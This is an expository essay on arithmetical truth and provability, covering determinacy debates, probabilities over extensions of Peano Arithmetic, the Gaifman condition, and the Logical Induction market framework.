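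Isaacson's thesis fits the proofs above quite well. Goodstein's proof uses infinite ordinals to establish a fact about ordinary numbers, and any proof of that fact must go beyond PA in some such way. But the boundary is hard to justify case by case. PA proves that Goodstein's sequence reaches 0 from each particular starting number, so by Isaacson's thesis each of those facts is directly perceptible but their generalisation is not. As the starting numbers grow, their ordinals become taller towers of ω, and any proof of readable length needs induction for more and more complicated properties, which makes "directly perceptible" a strained description of the later cases.

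Andreas Weiermann's work on a finite version of Kruskal's theorem, which is about tree diagrams, raises a similar problem. This version contains an adjustable number r. It is true for every r, but PA proves it only when r is at most a certain constant. A defender of Isaacson's thesis has to explain why our direct grasp of numbers should fail exactly when r exceeds that constant. "PA is consistent" is also equivalent to the statement that a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. Isaacson can reply that we believe this statement only because we know what the equation codes, but then whether a sentence is arithmetical depends on our reasons for believing it as well as on its subject matter.

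Isaacson's thesis also leaves open whether some well-known theorems are properly arithmetical. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used methods far beyond PA, and in 2025 it was still unknown whether PA proves the theorem. If it does not, Isaacson would have to say that the theorem is not properly arithmetical, even though it is about sums of powers.

Since Isaacson accepts that the unprovable sentences are true or false, the thesis leaves truth and provability as separate objects of uncertainty.

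### Whether there is always a fact to be uncertain about

A more radical doubt is whether every undecidable sentence has a truth value at all. PA is true of some structures with extra, nonstandard elements, and so is every stronger theory whose axioms we could list, so the axioms alone don't settle that by "number" we mean only 0, 1, 2 and so on. The philosophers Waxman and Warren call a sentence determinately true if it is true on every admissible interpretation, that is, every one that fits the way we use our words. If some admissible interpretations include extra elements, an independent sentence could be true on one and false on another.

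The traditional answer is a theorem that Richard Dedekind proved in 1888. Dedekind's axioms include induction for every collection of numbers, whereas PA's induction covers only properties that its language can express. Suppose that two structures satisfy Dedekind's axioms. We match the first zero with the second, the successor of the first zero with the successor of the second, and so on. The elements that have a match include zero and the successor of any element that has one, so by induction they include everything. Any two structures that satisfy the axioms are therefore copies of each other, a property logicians call categoricity, and the same sentences are true of both.

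A doubter will ask what fixes the meaning of "every collection", since Dedekind's axioms also have nonstandard models if we interpret the phrase as covering only some collections. A newer argument does not use this phrase. If two people each accept induction for any property they come to understand, including properties stated in the other's vocabulary, they can carry out Dedekind's matching together and prove that their numbers correspond. Cheng objects that this convinces only people who are willing to merge their languages. The proof also doesn't show that the numbers they share are determinate, because the combined language has nonstandard interpretations in which both people's numbers include extra elements that match each other.

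### The notion of a finite number

Most people who defend determinacy appeal to the idea of finiteness. The natural numbers are what we reach from 0 in finitely many steps, and few of us find "finitely many" vague. Hartry Field asked how the phrase could be precise if our limited use of it determines what it means, and suggested that the physical world might help fix its meaning. If time goes on forever, and only finitely many ticks of a clock separate any two moments, then "finite" could get its meaning from the ticks.

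Participants in the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list debated the proposal in 1998. *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field* objects that someone who finds "finitely many" indeterminate will also find the assumption about time indeterminate. Field (1998) agreed in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"* that the proposal would not persuade such a person. It was meant for people who already believe that "finite" is determinate and are puzzled about how it could be.

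Waxman and Warren ask what gives arithmetical sentences determinate truth values, and they argue that most philosophies of mathematics cannot explain this, even for basic arithmetic. Our practice with numbers seems to consist of rules that a program could list, and such rules leave some sentences undecided. In a separate paper, Warren and Waxman argue that a machine able to complete infinitely many steps would not help explain determinacy, even for Π1 sentences. One difficulty is that we would have to know that the machine's steps correspond to the ordinary numbers and no others.

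Arithmetic could be determinate even if no one can explain why, and some philosophers have tried to prove that it is. *Arithmetic is Determinate* (Goodsell 2021) derives this in a plural logic, which can quantify over several things at once, with an added operator for determinacy. The result covers Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture and the consistency of PA. Anyone who doubts that "finite" is determinate can also doubt the principles of this logic, but they then have to say which one they reject.

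Hamkins and Yang (2013), in *Satisfaction is not absolute*, argue that determinate arithmetical truth does not follow from determinate numbers. They prove that two models of set theory can have exactly the same natural numbers, with the same sums and products, while some arithmetical sentence is true in one and false in the other. The proof begins with a model whose numbers include nonstandard elements, some of which code "sentences" of nonstandard length. Because arithmetic cannot define its own truth, the model contains two such sentences, one true and one false, that no ordinary arithmetical property distinguishes. We can then rearrange the numbers, preserving all sums and products, so that the false sentence takes the true one's place. A copy of the model built on this rearrangement has the same numbers but gives the sentence in that place the opposite truth value.

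Roman Kossak objected that the sentence changes its meaning between the two models. Hamkins and Yang reply that it has the same structure and refers to the same numbers in both, so only its truth value changes. Others complain that the models are nonstandard, and Hamkins and Yang answer that whether "standard" has a definite meaning is part of the question. But they grant that the disputed sentence is never one of ordinary finite length. Two models with the same numbers always agree about the twin prime conjecture, for example. Their theorem therefore adds little to the doubt about "finite" for the sentences that mathematicians actually write.

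### Why Σ1 sentences are easier to defend

PA proves every Σ1 sentence that has an ordinary witness, so any such sentence is true on every admissible interpretation, including any with extra elements. A true Σ1 sentence is therefore determinately true, whatever we think about "finite".

If PA does not refute Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture holds for every even number that anyone could write down, and it seems to follow that it is true. Field accepted this reasoning if "finite" is determinate. If it is not determinate, "every number" might also cover extra elements, and the conjecture could then hold for all the genuine numbers without being determinately true. The mailing-list post *Simpson query* calls the possibility that every undecidable sentence is indeterminate, even the Π1 ones, "View W", for "weird".

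A difficulty for View W is that proofs are finite strings, so if "finite" is indeterminate, then "PA is consistent" and "PA does not prove S" may be indeterminate as well. Field conceded that "formally undecidable" would also become indeterminate. A philosopher who holds that all consistent theories of arithmetic are equally legitimate needs there to be a fact about which theories are consistent, and "this theory is consistent" is a Π1 sentence. So even people who doubt that arithmetic has a single correct theory have a reason to want Σ1 and Π1 sentences to be determinate.

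They do not have the same reason to want this for Π2 sentences. Some structures agree with the ordinary numbers about every Σ1 and Π1 sentence, but Goodstein's theorem is false in them. Such structures exist because adding all the true Π1 sentences to PA does not let it prove that any faster-growing functions always yield a value. A person who used a theory of such a structure would never wrongly predict whether a program halts.

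It is still awkward to accept determinacy for Π1 sentences but not for more complex ones. Someone who thinks that "this program never halts" is determinate already grants that "every step" has a definite range. The twin prime conjecture says that for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n. For each n, the claim that there is such a pair is a Σ1 sentence, which they accept as determinate, and "every n" has the same range as "every step". They could reply that a single event would falsify "this program never halts", while no single event would establish or refute the twin prime conjecture. But this difference concerns how we could find out the answer, and they would need a further argument to show that it affects whether the conjecture has a determinate truth value.

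### What a probability of truth would then measure

Suppose a person gives the twin prime conjecture a 90 percent chance of being determinately true, a 4 percent chance of being determinately false, and a 6 percent chance of being indeterminate. The first two figures add up to 94 percent, but the ordinary rules of probability require the probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 100 percent. The person could divide the remaining 6 percent between the conjecture and its negation, but no fact about numbers would make one division more accurate than another.

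They could also follow *Simpson query*, according to which an indeterminate sentence is still true or false, "but not determinately so". The two probabilities would then add up to 100 percent. But it would be unclear what the person was uncertain about, since nothing in the world or in our use of words would settle the answer.

If some arithmetical sentences had no determinate truth value, a coherent probability distribution over the complete extensions of PA would still be well defined mathematically. But we could no longer interpret an extension's weight as the chance that it is the list of all arithmetical truths, because there would be no single such list. If the indeterminacy began only with Π2 sentences, such as the twin prime conjecture, "PA proves the twin prime conjecture" would still have a determinate truth value because it is a Σ1 sentence. Its probability would therefore have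 its usual meaning, even if the probability of the conjecture itself did not.

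## The probability of being true and the probability of being provable

Let us assume that every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false and, for now, that PA is sound. PA then proves no false sentence and refutes no true one, which leaves four possibilities:

| | PA settles it | PA leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence is true | true and provable | true and independent (impossible for Σ1 sentences) |
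| The sentence is false | false and refutable | false and independent (impossible for Π1 sentences) |

Both impossible cases follow from the fact that PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. All four cells are possible for a Π2 sentence.

Someone who is unsure about a sentence can divide their probability among the cells. The top row adds up to the probability that the sentence is true, and the top left cell alone is the probability that PA proves it. So for any sentence:

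P(true) = P(provable) + P(true and independent)

For a Σ1 sentence σ, the last term is 0. For a Π1 sentence π, every case of independence is a case of truth. This gives two identities:

P(σ is true) = P(PA proves σ)

P(π is true) = P(PA proves π) + P(π is independent)

The second is the same as saying that π is true unless PA refutes it.

The identities do not require full coherence. A fully coherent reasoner who was certain of the axioms would give "PA proves S" probability 1 whenever PA does prove S, which nobody can do for open conjectures. The figures below describe a reasoner who has not worked out all of PA's consequences, but whose four cells add up to 1, with 0 in the impossible cells. Whether a computer program could assign such probabilities to every sentence at once is a separate problem.

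### The same figures for three kinds of sentence

Suppose someone gives a 0.05 probability that PA refutes Goldbach's conjecture, 0.80 that PA proves it, and 0.15 that it is independent of PA. The conjecture is a Π1 sentence, so its probability of being true is 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95.

If they learn that the conjecture is independent of PA, this probability rises to 1. If they learn only that PA does not prove it, the probability falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75, because this rules out the largest block of cases in which the conjecture is true and none of the cases in which it is false. They could learn that PA does not prove the conjecture without learning that it is independent. If someone showed that PA proves "if Goldbach's conjecture is true, then PA is consistent", then by the second incompleteness theorem PA could not prove the conjecture. But the conjecture could still be false, since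 a false sentence implies everything.

Weaker evidence works the same way. Suppose a search for counterexamples had an even chance of finding one if the conjecture were false, and found none. The weight on "refutable" halves, and the probability that the conjecture is true rises to about 0.97. Suppose instead that a search for proofs had an even chance of success if a proof existed, and failed. The weight on "provable" halves, so the probability of independence rises from 0.15 to 0.25, but the probability of truth falls to about 0.92. A long history of failed attempts to prove a Π1 conjecture is therefore evidence that it is independent, and also some evidence that it is false.

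A Σ1 sentence with the figures 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15 has only a 0.80 probability of being true. For a Π2 sentence, these figures don't determine the probability of being true, which also depends on how the 0.15 divides between true and false. In the table below, the Π2 sentence has a probability of 0.12 for "true and independent" and 0.03 for "false and independent".

| What the person learns | Σ1: P(true) | Π2: P(true) | Π1: P(true) |
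|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| The sentence is independent | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| PA does not prove it | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| PA does not refute it | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1 |
| PA either proves or refutes it | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The last row is the same for all three kinds of sentence, because once a sentence is known to be resolvable, its truth and its provability have the same probability. Learning that a Π1 sentence is resolvable slightly lowers the probability that it is true, since this rules out the cases in which it is true but independent.

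To divide the 0.15 for a Π2 sentence, we need evidence about its truth that does not come from proofs in PA. We have such evidence for the twin prime conjecture. The number of pairs found so far closely matches a formula that G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proposed in 1923, and if the formula is right, there are infinitely many pairs. This match is evidence that the conjecture is true, but it is hard to see how it could be evidence about whether PA proves it.

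### Known to be independent, but not known to be true

*Is the twin prime conjecture independent of Peano Arithmetic?* (Berarducci, Fornasiero and Hamkins, 2021) constructs a Π2 sentence that we know to be independent of PA and whose truth is exactly as uncertain as that of the twin prime conjecture. Let PA+ be PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent". The sentence, φ, is "if PA is consistent, then PA+ is consistent and there are infinitely many twin primes".

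If PA proved φ, then PA+ would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. If PA refuted φ, it would prove the "if" part, "PA is consistent", which the theorem also rules out. So φ is independent of PA. But PA and PA+ are consistent, so φ is true if and only if there are infinitely many twin primes. A person who gives the twin prime conjecture a 0.92 chance of being true should assign probability 0.92 to "φ is true and independent" and 0.08 to "φ is false and independent".

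It would be cheating, as Berarducci and colleagues say, to conclude that the twin prime conjecture is independent of PA. The equivalence between φ and the usual formulation is provable in set theory but not in PA, and φ would still be independent even if someone proved the conjecture in PA.

No open Π1 conjecture can be in the same position, since a proof of its independence would settle its truth. But rewording a Π1 sentence can change whether it is provable. For example, "PA is consistent, and Goldbach's conjecture is true" is also a Π1 sentence, and it is true exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is. PA cannot prove it, because PA cannot prove its own consistency, and PA refutes it exactly if the conjecture is false. The person with the figures above should therefore give the new sentence a 0.05 chance of being refutable and a 0.95 chance of being independent. Its probability of being true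 is still 0.95, but its probability of being provable is 0, down from 0.80 for the original conjecture.

So the question "How likely is it that PA proves this conjecture?" has no definite answer until we choose a sentence to express the conjecture. Normally we choose the natural one, but it is hard to say precisely what makes it natural. Logical form does not distinguish it, because φ and the usual formulation are both Π2 sentences. The best criterion Berarducci and colleagues can suggest is the intended meaning, "however vague it may be".

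### Doubts about PA

A person who is not certain that PA is sound has to allow for sentences that are false but provable, or true but refutable. If PA is inconsistent, every sentence is both provable and refutable.

Even if PA is unsound, it proves every true Σ1 sentence, so the probability that a Σ1 sentence σ is true is at most the probability that PA proves σ. These probabilities differ by the probability that PA proves σ but σ is false, which is at most the probability that PA is not Σ1-sound.

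For example, let σ be "Goldbach's conjecture is false". Suppose a person thinks there is a 1 percent chance that PA is inconsistent, considers this irrelevant to Goldbach's conjecture, and gives σ a probability of 0.05. If PA is inconsistent, it proves σ whether or not σ is true, so the person's probability that PA proves σ is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.0595.

Suppose somebody finds a PA proof of σ that gives no clue to the counterexample. The probability of σ rises only to 0.05/0.0595, or about 0.84. The proof also raises the probability that PA is inconsistent from 1 percent to about 17 percent. Finding an even number that is not the sum of two primes would remove the remaining doubt about σ, since anyone could check it without relying on PA's more powerful axioms. But 1 percent is a very high probability for PA being inconsistent. If that probability were one in a million, the proof alone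 would raise the probability of σ to 0.99998.

Someone can also be coherent and certain of every theorem of PA without being certain that PA is sound. A coherent distribution can give some weight to complete extensions of PA that contain "PA proves 0 = 1", even though 0 = 1 itself has probability 0. More generally, if PA does not prove a Σ1 sentence σ, then by Löb's theorem it does not prove "if PA proves σ, then σ" either. Some complete extension of PA therefore contains both "PA proves σ" and the negation of σ, and a coherent distribution can give weight to such extensions too. Since PA does prove "if σ, then PA proves σ", coherence guarantees that σ is at most as probable as "PA proves σ", but equality requires the further assumption that PA is Σ1-sound, at least for σ.

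As with large cardinal axioms, a theory's consistency is enough to trust its proofs of Π1 sentences, but not its proofs of Σ1 or Π2 sentences. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, give the example of ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, so is this theory, but a proof in it would hardly persuade anyone that a sentence was true. They also imagine a mathematician who accepts ZFC, the axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals (infinite sets too large for ZFC to prove that they exist), and, because of earlier work, the consistency of Lean. This mathematician should believe a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, because Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences as the set theory the mathematician already accepts. Lean's consistency alone would not justify that belief, since the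 conjecture is a Π2 sentence.

### The Riemann hypothesis

That result also bears on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet know from the proof alone whether PA proves it.

The hypothesis is about a function of complex numbers, the Riemann zeta function, so we first need an arithmetical sentence to stand for it. Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, supplies one. Let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The hypothesis is true if and only if, for every n from 1 up, the divisors of n add up to at most

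H + exp(H) × log(H)

where exp is the exponential function and log the natural logarithm. The divisors of 12, for instance, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28, and the bound is about 28.32. If some n broke the bound, a calculation to enough decimal places would show it. "Every n obeys the bound" is therefore a Π1 sentence.

Testing values of n would have been a poor way to judge the hypothesis. Lagarias notes that even if it were false, nearly all numbers would satisfy the bound and any exception would be very large. Small numbers would therefore probably satisfy the bound whether or not the hypothesis was true.

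Before the proof, all three possibilities for a Π1 sentence were open for the Riemann Hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis*, a survey from February 2026, still placed it among the statements that might be true but unprovable. According to the blog post *Approaches to Riemann hypothesis using methods outside number theory* (2013), the logician Saharon Shelah had described a "dream" of showing that the hypothesis is unprovable in PA but provable in some stronger theory.

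The second half of that dream has come true. On 21 November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that Alpöge's proof is correct and that it proves the right statement, the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

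Those axioms and Lean's built-in rules are far stronger than PA. Together they prove the same arithmetical sentences as the set theory with inaccessible cardinals that Bresolin and Mamino describe. So the Lean proof establishes that this system proves Lagarias's sentence, and that the sentence is true. It also rules out a refutation in PA, but it does not by itself show whether PA proves the sentence or the sentence is independent of PA. Someone who had given the hypothesis probabilities of 0.05 for "refutable in PA", 0.80 for "provable in PA" and 0.15 for "independent", and then learned only that it was true, would give 0.84 to "provable in PA" and 0.16 to "independent".

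There is some reason to go higher than 0.84. The proof may not need all of Lean's strength, just as a Lean proof of 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't. The logician Gaisi Takeuti developed a version of complex analysis that is a conservative extension of PA, meaning that any arithmetical sentence it proves is already a theorem of PA. Takeuti remarked that the classical analytic number theory in a standard textbook on the primes can be carried out in this system, so using complex numbers is no obstacle in itself. The arguments linking the various forms of the hypothesis use classical methods, which suggests that they fit into the system too. If they do, PA proves those forms equivalent, and it doesn't matter which one we choose.

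In *The Decidability of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Broughan (2023) uses Takeuti's system to argue that the hypothesis is "decidable in PA". The argument divides the relevant part of the complex plane into numbered regions and aims to show that a program can tell, for each region, whether it contains a counterexample. This does not imply that PA proves or refutes the claim that no region contains one. Similarly, a program can tell whether any given even number is the sum of two primes, but Goldbach's conjecture may still be independent of PA.

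The direct way to show that PA proves the hypothesis is to take a proof of it and replace every step that needs more than PA. Showing that PA does not prove it would probably be harder. The method used for Goodstein's theorem, finding a function that grows too fast for PA, does not work for Π1 sentences. One remaining option would be to show that PA proves that the hypothesis implies PA's consistency.

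## What computable probabilities can do with undecidable sentences

A person can give Goldbach's conjecture a sensible probability without having a view about every other sentence of arithmetic, but a program that has to assign probabilities to all of them has much less freedom. In the 1950s Putnam required that the language of such a system be rich enough to state scientific hypotheses and that its probabilities be accessible, ideally by computation. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these requirements conflict once the language includes arithmetic.

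### The Gaifman condition

The Gaifman condition, which Gaifman introduced in 1964, requires the probability that every number has a property F to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that 0, 1, ..., n all have F. Equivalently, the probability that some number has F must be the limit of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, ..., n has it. The condition reflects the idea that a general claim about numbers can fail only at some ordinary number. Mercier and colleagues prove that coherent probabilities satisfy it if we consider only structures in which every element is an ordinary number.

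Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true. For each n, PA proves that every even number from 4 to n is the sum of two primes, so a coherent reasoner gives each of these sentences probability 1. By the Gaifman condition, the conjecture also has probability 1. If the conjecture is false, PA refutes it and its probability is 0. Without the Gaifman condition, coherence would allow a probability of 0.7 if the conjecture were independent of PA. The other 0.3 would go to complete extensions of PA whose models all contain a nonstandard counterexample.

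The same thing happens to every other sentence of arithmetic:

1. PA proves every true bounded sentence and refutes every false one, so coherence gives them probabilities 1 and 0.
2. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, which therefore has probability 1. If "some number has F" is false, PA refutes "at least one of 0, ..., n has F" for every n. These sentences all have probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does the Σ1 sentence.
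3. A Π1 sentence is the negation of a Σ1 sentence, so it has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
4. A Π2 sentence says that a certain Σ1 sentence holds for every n. If all of these Σ1 sentences are true, each has probability 1, and so does any finite number of them taken together. The limit is therefore 1. If one of them is false, every combination that includes it has probability 0, so the limit is 0.
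5. We can continue in this way, one "every number" or "some number" at a time. Any sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to a bounded sentence with finitely many of these phrases in front, so the argument covers them all.

Only one coherent assignment over PA therefore satisfies the Gaifman condition, and it gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. (Where Mercier and colleagues state this theorem, a misprint makes the probability of "A or B" the product of the two probabilities for incompatible sentences, when it should be the sum. Their proof also cites only Σ1-completeness for the Σ1 sentences, but the false ones need the Gaifman condition as well.)

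If a formula of arithmetic defined these probabilities, then "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. So no such formula exists, and no machine could compute the probabilities, even with a halting oracle or any of the stronger oracles reached by repeating Turing's construction finitely many times.

Gaifman and Marc Snir, who developed a framework of this kind in 1982, knew about this problem. They were mainly interested in empirical claims, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", and took the truths of arithmetic as given, with probability 1. They therefore called a set of probabilities definable if a formula defined the probabilities of the simplest empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues reply that this excludes the mathematical sentences that were the reason for using a rich language.

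*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) notes that the Gaifman condition also conflicts with giving a positive probability to every sentence that the axioms do not refute. For example, PA does not refute "PA is inconsistent", but under the Gaifman condition this sentence has probability 0.

### Coherence without the condition

Mercier and colleagues then drop the Gaifman condition and require only coherence over PA. Some coherent probabilities are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to them. To construct one, we start with PA and go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order. We add each sentence unless the theory so far refutes it, in which case we add its negation. A halting oracle could decide whether each sentence is refuted, so a program without the oracle can converge on the answers. This produces a complete extension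 of PA, and we give its sentences probability 1 and all others probability 0.

A reasoner with these probabilities could never learn anything, because updating on evidence does not change a probability of 0 or 1. Mixing several extensions fixes this. For example, we could build one extension from PA plus "PA is consistent" and another from PA plus "PA is inconsistent", then weight them 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture is still coherent and limit-computable, and it assigns "PA is consistent" a probability of 0.9.

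No coherent probabilities over PA are computable. Suppose that a program could calculate them to any accuracy. We could go through the sentences in order and choose either each sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of our choices above 0. At least one of the two options always does this, and we can find one by calculating both joint probabilities more and more accurately. Anything that PA refutes, including the negation of any theorem, has probability 0, so our choices would be consistent and would include every theorem of PA. We would therefore have a program that recognises the sentences of a complete, consistent extension of PA, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

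This result also applies to a program that produces only lower bounds, rising towards the right probability for every sentence. A lower bound for a sentence's negation gives an upper bound for the sentence, so we could calculate the probability to any accuracy by waiting until the two bounds were close enough.

Mercier and colleagues conclude that limit-computable probabilities are useless to finite reasoners. At any stage, the current estimate may be far from the final value, and we can't tell whether it is too high or too low. They contrast these probabilities with statistical methods that also rely on a limit but have known rates of convergence.

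Their criticism is fair if a method guarantees only convergence. A program could assign arbitrary probabilities to "8,633 is prime" until it found the factors, then switch to 0, and still converge to coherent probabilities. But we can also require the estimates to be reasonable before they converge, and some limit-computable methods meet such requirements.

### Believing true Π1 sentences

Could a limit-computable method satisfy a small part of the Gaifman condition, requiring only that the probability of every true Π1 sentence converge to 1? This seems a natural way to learn from examples. If we keep checking even numbers and never find a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, we might expect to become more and more confident of it.

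Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that if a computable method becomes certain in the limit of every true Π1 sentence and satisfies some plausible coherence conditions, then it gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises the result in its announcement of their report, *New report*.

We can prove a version of this result with a relative of the star-printing program D. Assume the following about a program that outputs estimates:

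- For each sentence, the estimates converge to a limiting probability.
- Every true Π1 sentence has limiting probability 1.
- If PA proves that two sentences are not both true, their limiting probabilities add up to at most 1.

Let E be a program that repeatedly calculates the estimate for the sentence "E prints infinitely many stars". It prints its first star when it finds an estimate below 1, its second when it finds a later estimate below 1/2, its third when it finds a still later one below 1/3, and so on.

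Suppose E prints only finitely many stars. Then for some step s, "E prints no star after step s" is a true Π1 sentence, so its limiting probability is 1. It is incompatible with "E prints infinitely many stars", which therefore has limiting probability 0. The estimates for this second sentence must eventually fall below the threshold for E's next star, so E prints another star after step s. This contradicts the choice of s, so E prints infinitely many stars.

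"E prints infinitely many stars" is therefore a true Π2 sentence. But E can print infinitely many stars only if the estimates for this sentence fall below 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every later threshold, so the sentence's limiting probability is 0. The sentence can be fairly short, because E is not much longer than the program that produces the estimates.

This sentence is true, so PA does not refute it, yet the method becomes certain that it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues describe Sawin and Demski's result in *Logical Induction* as a conflict between four requirements: computable estimates, certainty in the limit about true Π1 sentences, a very weak form of coherence, and a limiting probability of 0 only for refutable sentences and 1 only for provable ones.

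With full coherence over PA, the first two requirements already conflict. If the probabilities are limit-computable, a halting oracle can determine when an estimate will never again change by more than a given amount. We could therefore use the oracle to choose sentences as before, keeping their joint probability above 0. An ordinary agent could converge on the resulting complete theory, which would contain every sentence that has probability 1. But by Jeroslow's theorem, any such theory omits some true Π1 sentence, which therefore cannot have probability 1.

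There are coherent probabilities that give 1 to every true Π1 sentence, and a machine with an oracle for Π2 sentences could compute some of them. But if an ordinary program's probabilities converge to a coherent limit, that limit gives some true Π1 sentence a probability below 1.

### Reasonable estimates before the limit

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, require a program's estimates to respect certain logical patterns before it finds the relevant proofs. One of their requirements concerns three lists of sentences that a fast program can print. If PA proves, for every n, that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true, then the three estimates at stage n must add up to nearly 1 for large n. (Here "fast" means that the time needed to print the nth sentence grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

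If we fill two of the lists with contradictions, the third must consist of theorems, and the estimate for the nth theorem at stage n tends to 1. This holds even if the proofs are so long that the program has no chance of finding them by stage n. It requires a fast program that can print the theorems, but that program doesn't have to print their proofs.

The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the requirements. In an idealised version, we choose programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, and let each print a list of sentences. We accept a list if it is consistent with PA and everything accepted so far. Repeating this forever produces a random complete extension of PA, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that the extension contains it. The actual algorithm approximates this process, using longer and longer consistency checks.

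Every sentence that PA does not refute has a positive probability under this process, because the first program we choose might print that sentence and nothing else. But inductive coherence does not guarantee some sensible estimates. For example, we would like "the googolth digit of π is a 7" to have a probability of about 10 percent until someone can calculate the digit.

### A market in sentences

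*Logical Induction* derives this and many other properties from a single condition about betting. It treats the probabilities as market prices. Each day, the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover adds the sentences it proves in PA to a list.

The theorem-prover will never decide an independent sentence, so we need a way to value shares that may never pay out. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that respects the rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if". When the theorem-prover proves a sentence, it rules out the worlds in which that sentence is false. We can value a trader's shares in each remaining world and subtract what the trader has paid. For example, a trader who buys one share in Goldbach's conjecture for 60 cents is 40 cents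 ahead in the worlds where the conjecture is true and 60 cents behind in the worlds where it is false. If the conjecture is independent of PA, both kinds of world remain forever.

A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell. It must be fast, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices. It exploits the market if there is a limit to how much it can ever lose in any remaining world, but no limit to how much it can gain in some of them. The logical induction criterion is that no such trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion is a logical inductor.

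This is a weaker form of the standard betting argument for coherence, because it rules out only prices that a fast trader could exploit without limit. A market may lose money on hard calculations for a while, as long as no simple strategy keeps winning.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such prices. For any one trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader, limits how much each can lose, and each day searches for prices that leave the large trader almost nothing to gain. They describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, partly because they have only poor bounds on how soon its guarantees take effect.

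Three simple strategies show how the criterion constrains the prices.

Suppose a share in S and a share in "not S" together cost less than 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy both on each of those days. In every world, exactly one of them is worth a dollar, so each purchase gains at least 10 cents. The trader's gains would have no limit, so the criterion rules out such prices. Similar arguments show that the limiting probabilities are coherent over PA.

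Now suppose the price of S keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy a share each time it was cheap and sell it when it was expensive, making at least 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share. This works whether S is true, false or independent, so the price of every sentence must converge. *Asymptotic logical uncertainty connection to random logical extensions* points out that it was unclear whether an earlier algorithm, designed to pass the Benford test, assigned convergent probabilities to independent sentences.

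Finally, suppose a fast program prints one theorem of PA each day, and that day's theorem costs less than 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share, wait for the theorem-prover to prove the sentence, and then look for the next cheap theorem. It would never risk more than 90 cents at a time, and its gains would have no limit. So the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to one dollar, even if the theorem-prover takes far longer than n days to reach it. (Since orders must vary continuously with prices, a real trader would buy a fraction of a share that grew as the price fell.)

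### What a logical inductor learns about halting

The result about lists of theorems implies several results about programs. Suppose a fast program prints a list of programs, all of which halt. PA proves that each one halts, so on day n a logical inductor over PA gives "the nth program halts" a probability that tends to 1. This holds even if the programs take so long to halt that nobody could run them.

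For example, let the nth program calculate the Goodstein sequence that starts from n and halt when it reaches 0. For each n, PA proves that the nth program halts, but PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, which says that all of them halt. The result about lists requires only the individual proofs, so the probability that the nth program halts tends to 1, while the limiting probability of Goodstein's theorem is below 1.

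Suppose that none of the programs on a list halts, and that PA proves this for each one separately. The nth program might, for example, start with 2n, keep adding 2, and halt at the first odd number. For any such list, the probability on day n that the nth program halts tends to 0 as n grows.

It is different if the programs never halt but PA can't prove it, as with the contradiction hunter, which looks for a PA proof of 0 = 1. PA does not refute "the contradiction hunter halts", so the market's probability for this sentence converges to a value above 0.

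But for any computable function f, such as the one that takes n to a tower of n 3s, the inductor's probability on day n that the contradiction hunter halts within f(n) steps does tend to 0. The hunter does not halt within f(n) steps for any n, and PA proves each case because a finite calculation would settle it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this result for any list of programs that a fast program can print, provided that none of them halts.

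For each standard n, the limiting probability that the hunter is still running after n steps is 1, but the limiting probability that it never halts is below 1. These results are compatible because the difference is the probability assigned to complete extensions of PA that hold only in structures where the hunter halts after a nonstandard number of steps. The Gaifman condition would rule out this difference.

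The results about consistency follow in the same way. Let the nth sentence be "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols", where f(n) is again a tower of n 3s. Each of these sentences is a theorem of PA, and the probability given to the nth sentence on day n tends to 1. But "PA is consistent" is independent of PA, and its probability never reaches 1, even in the limit.

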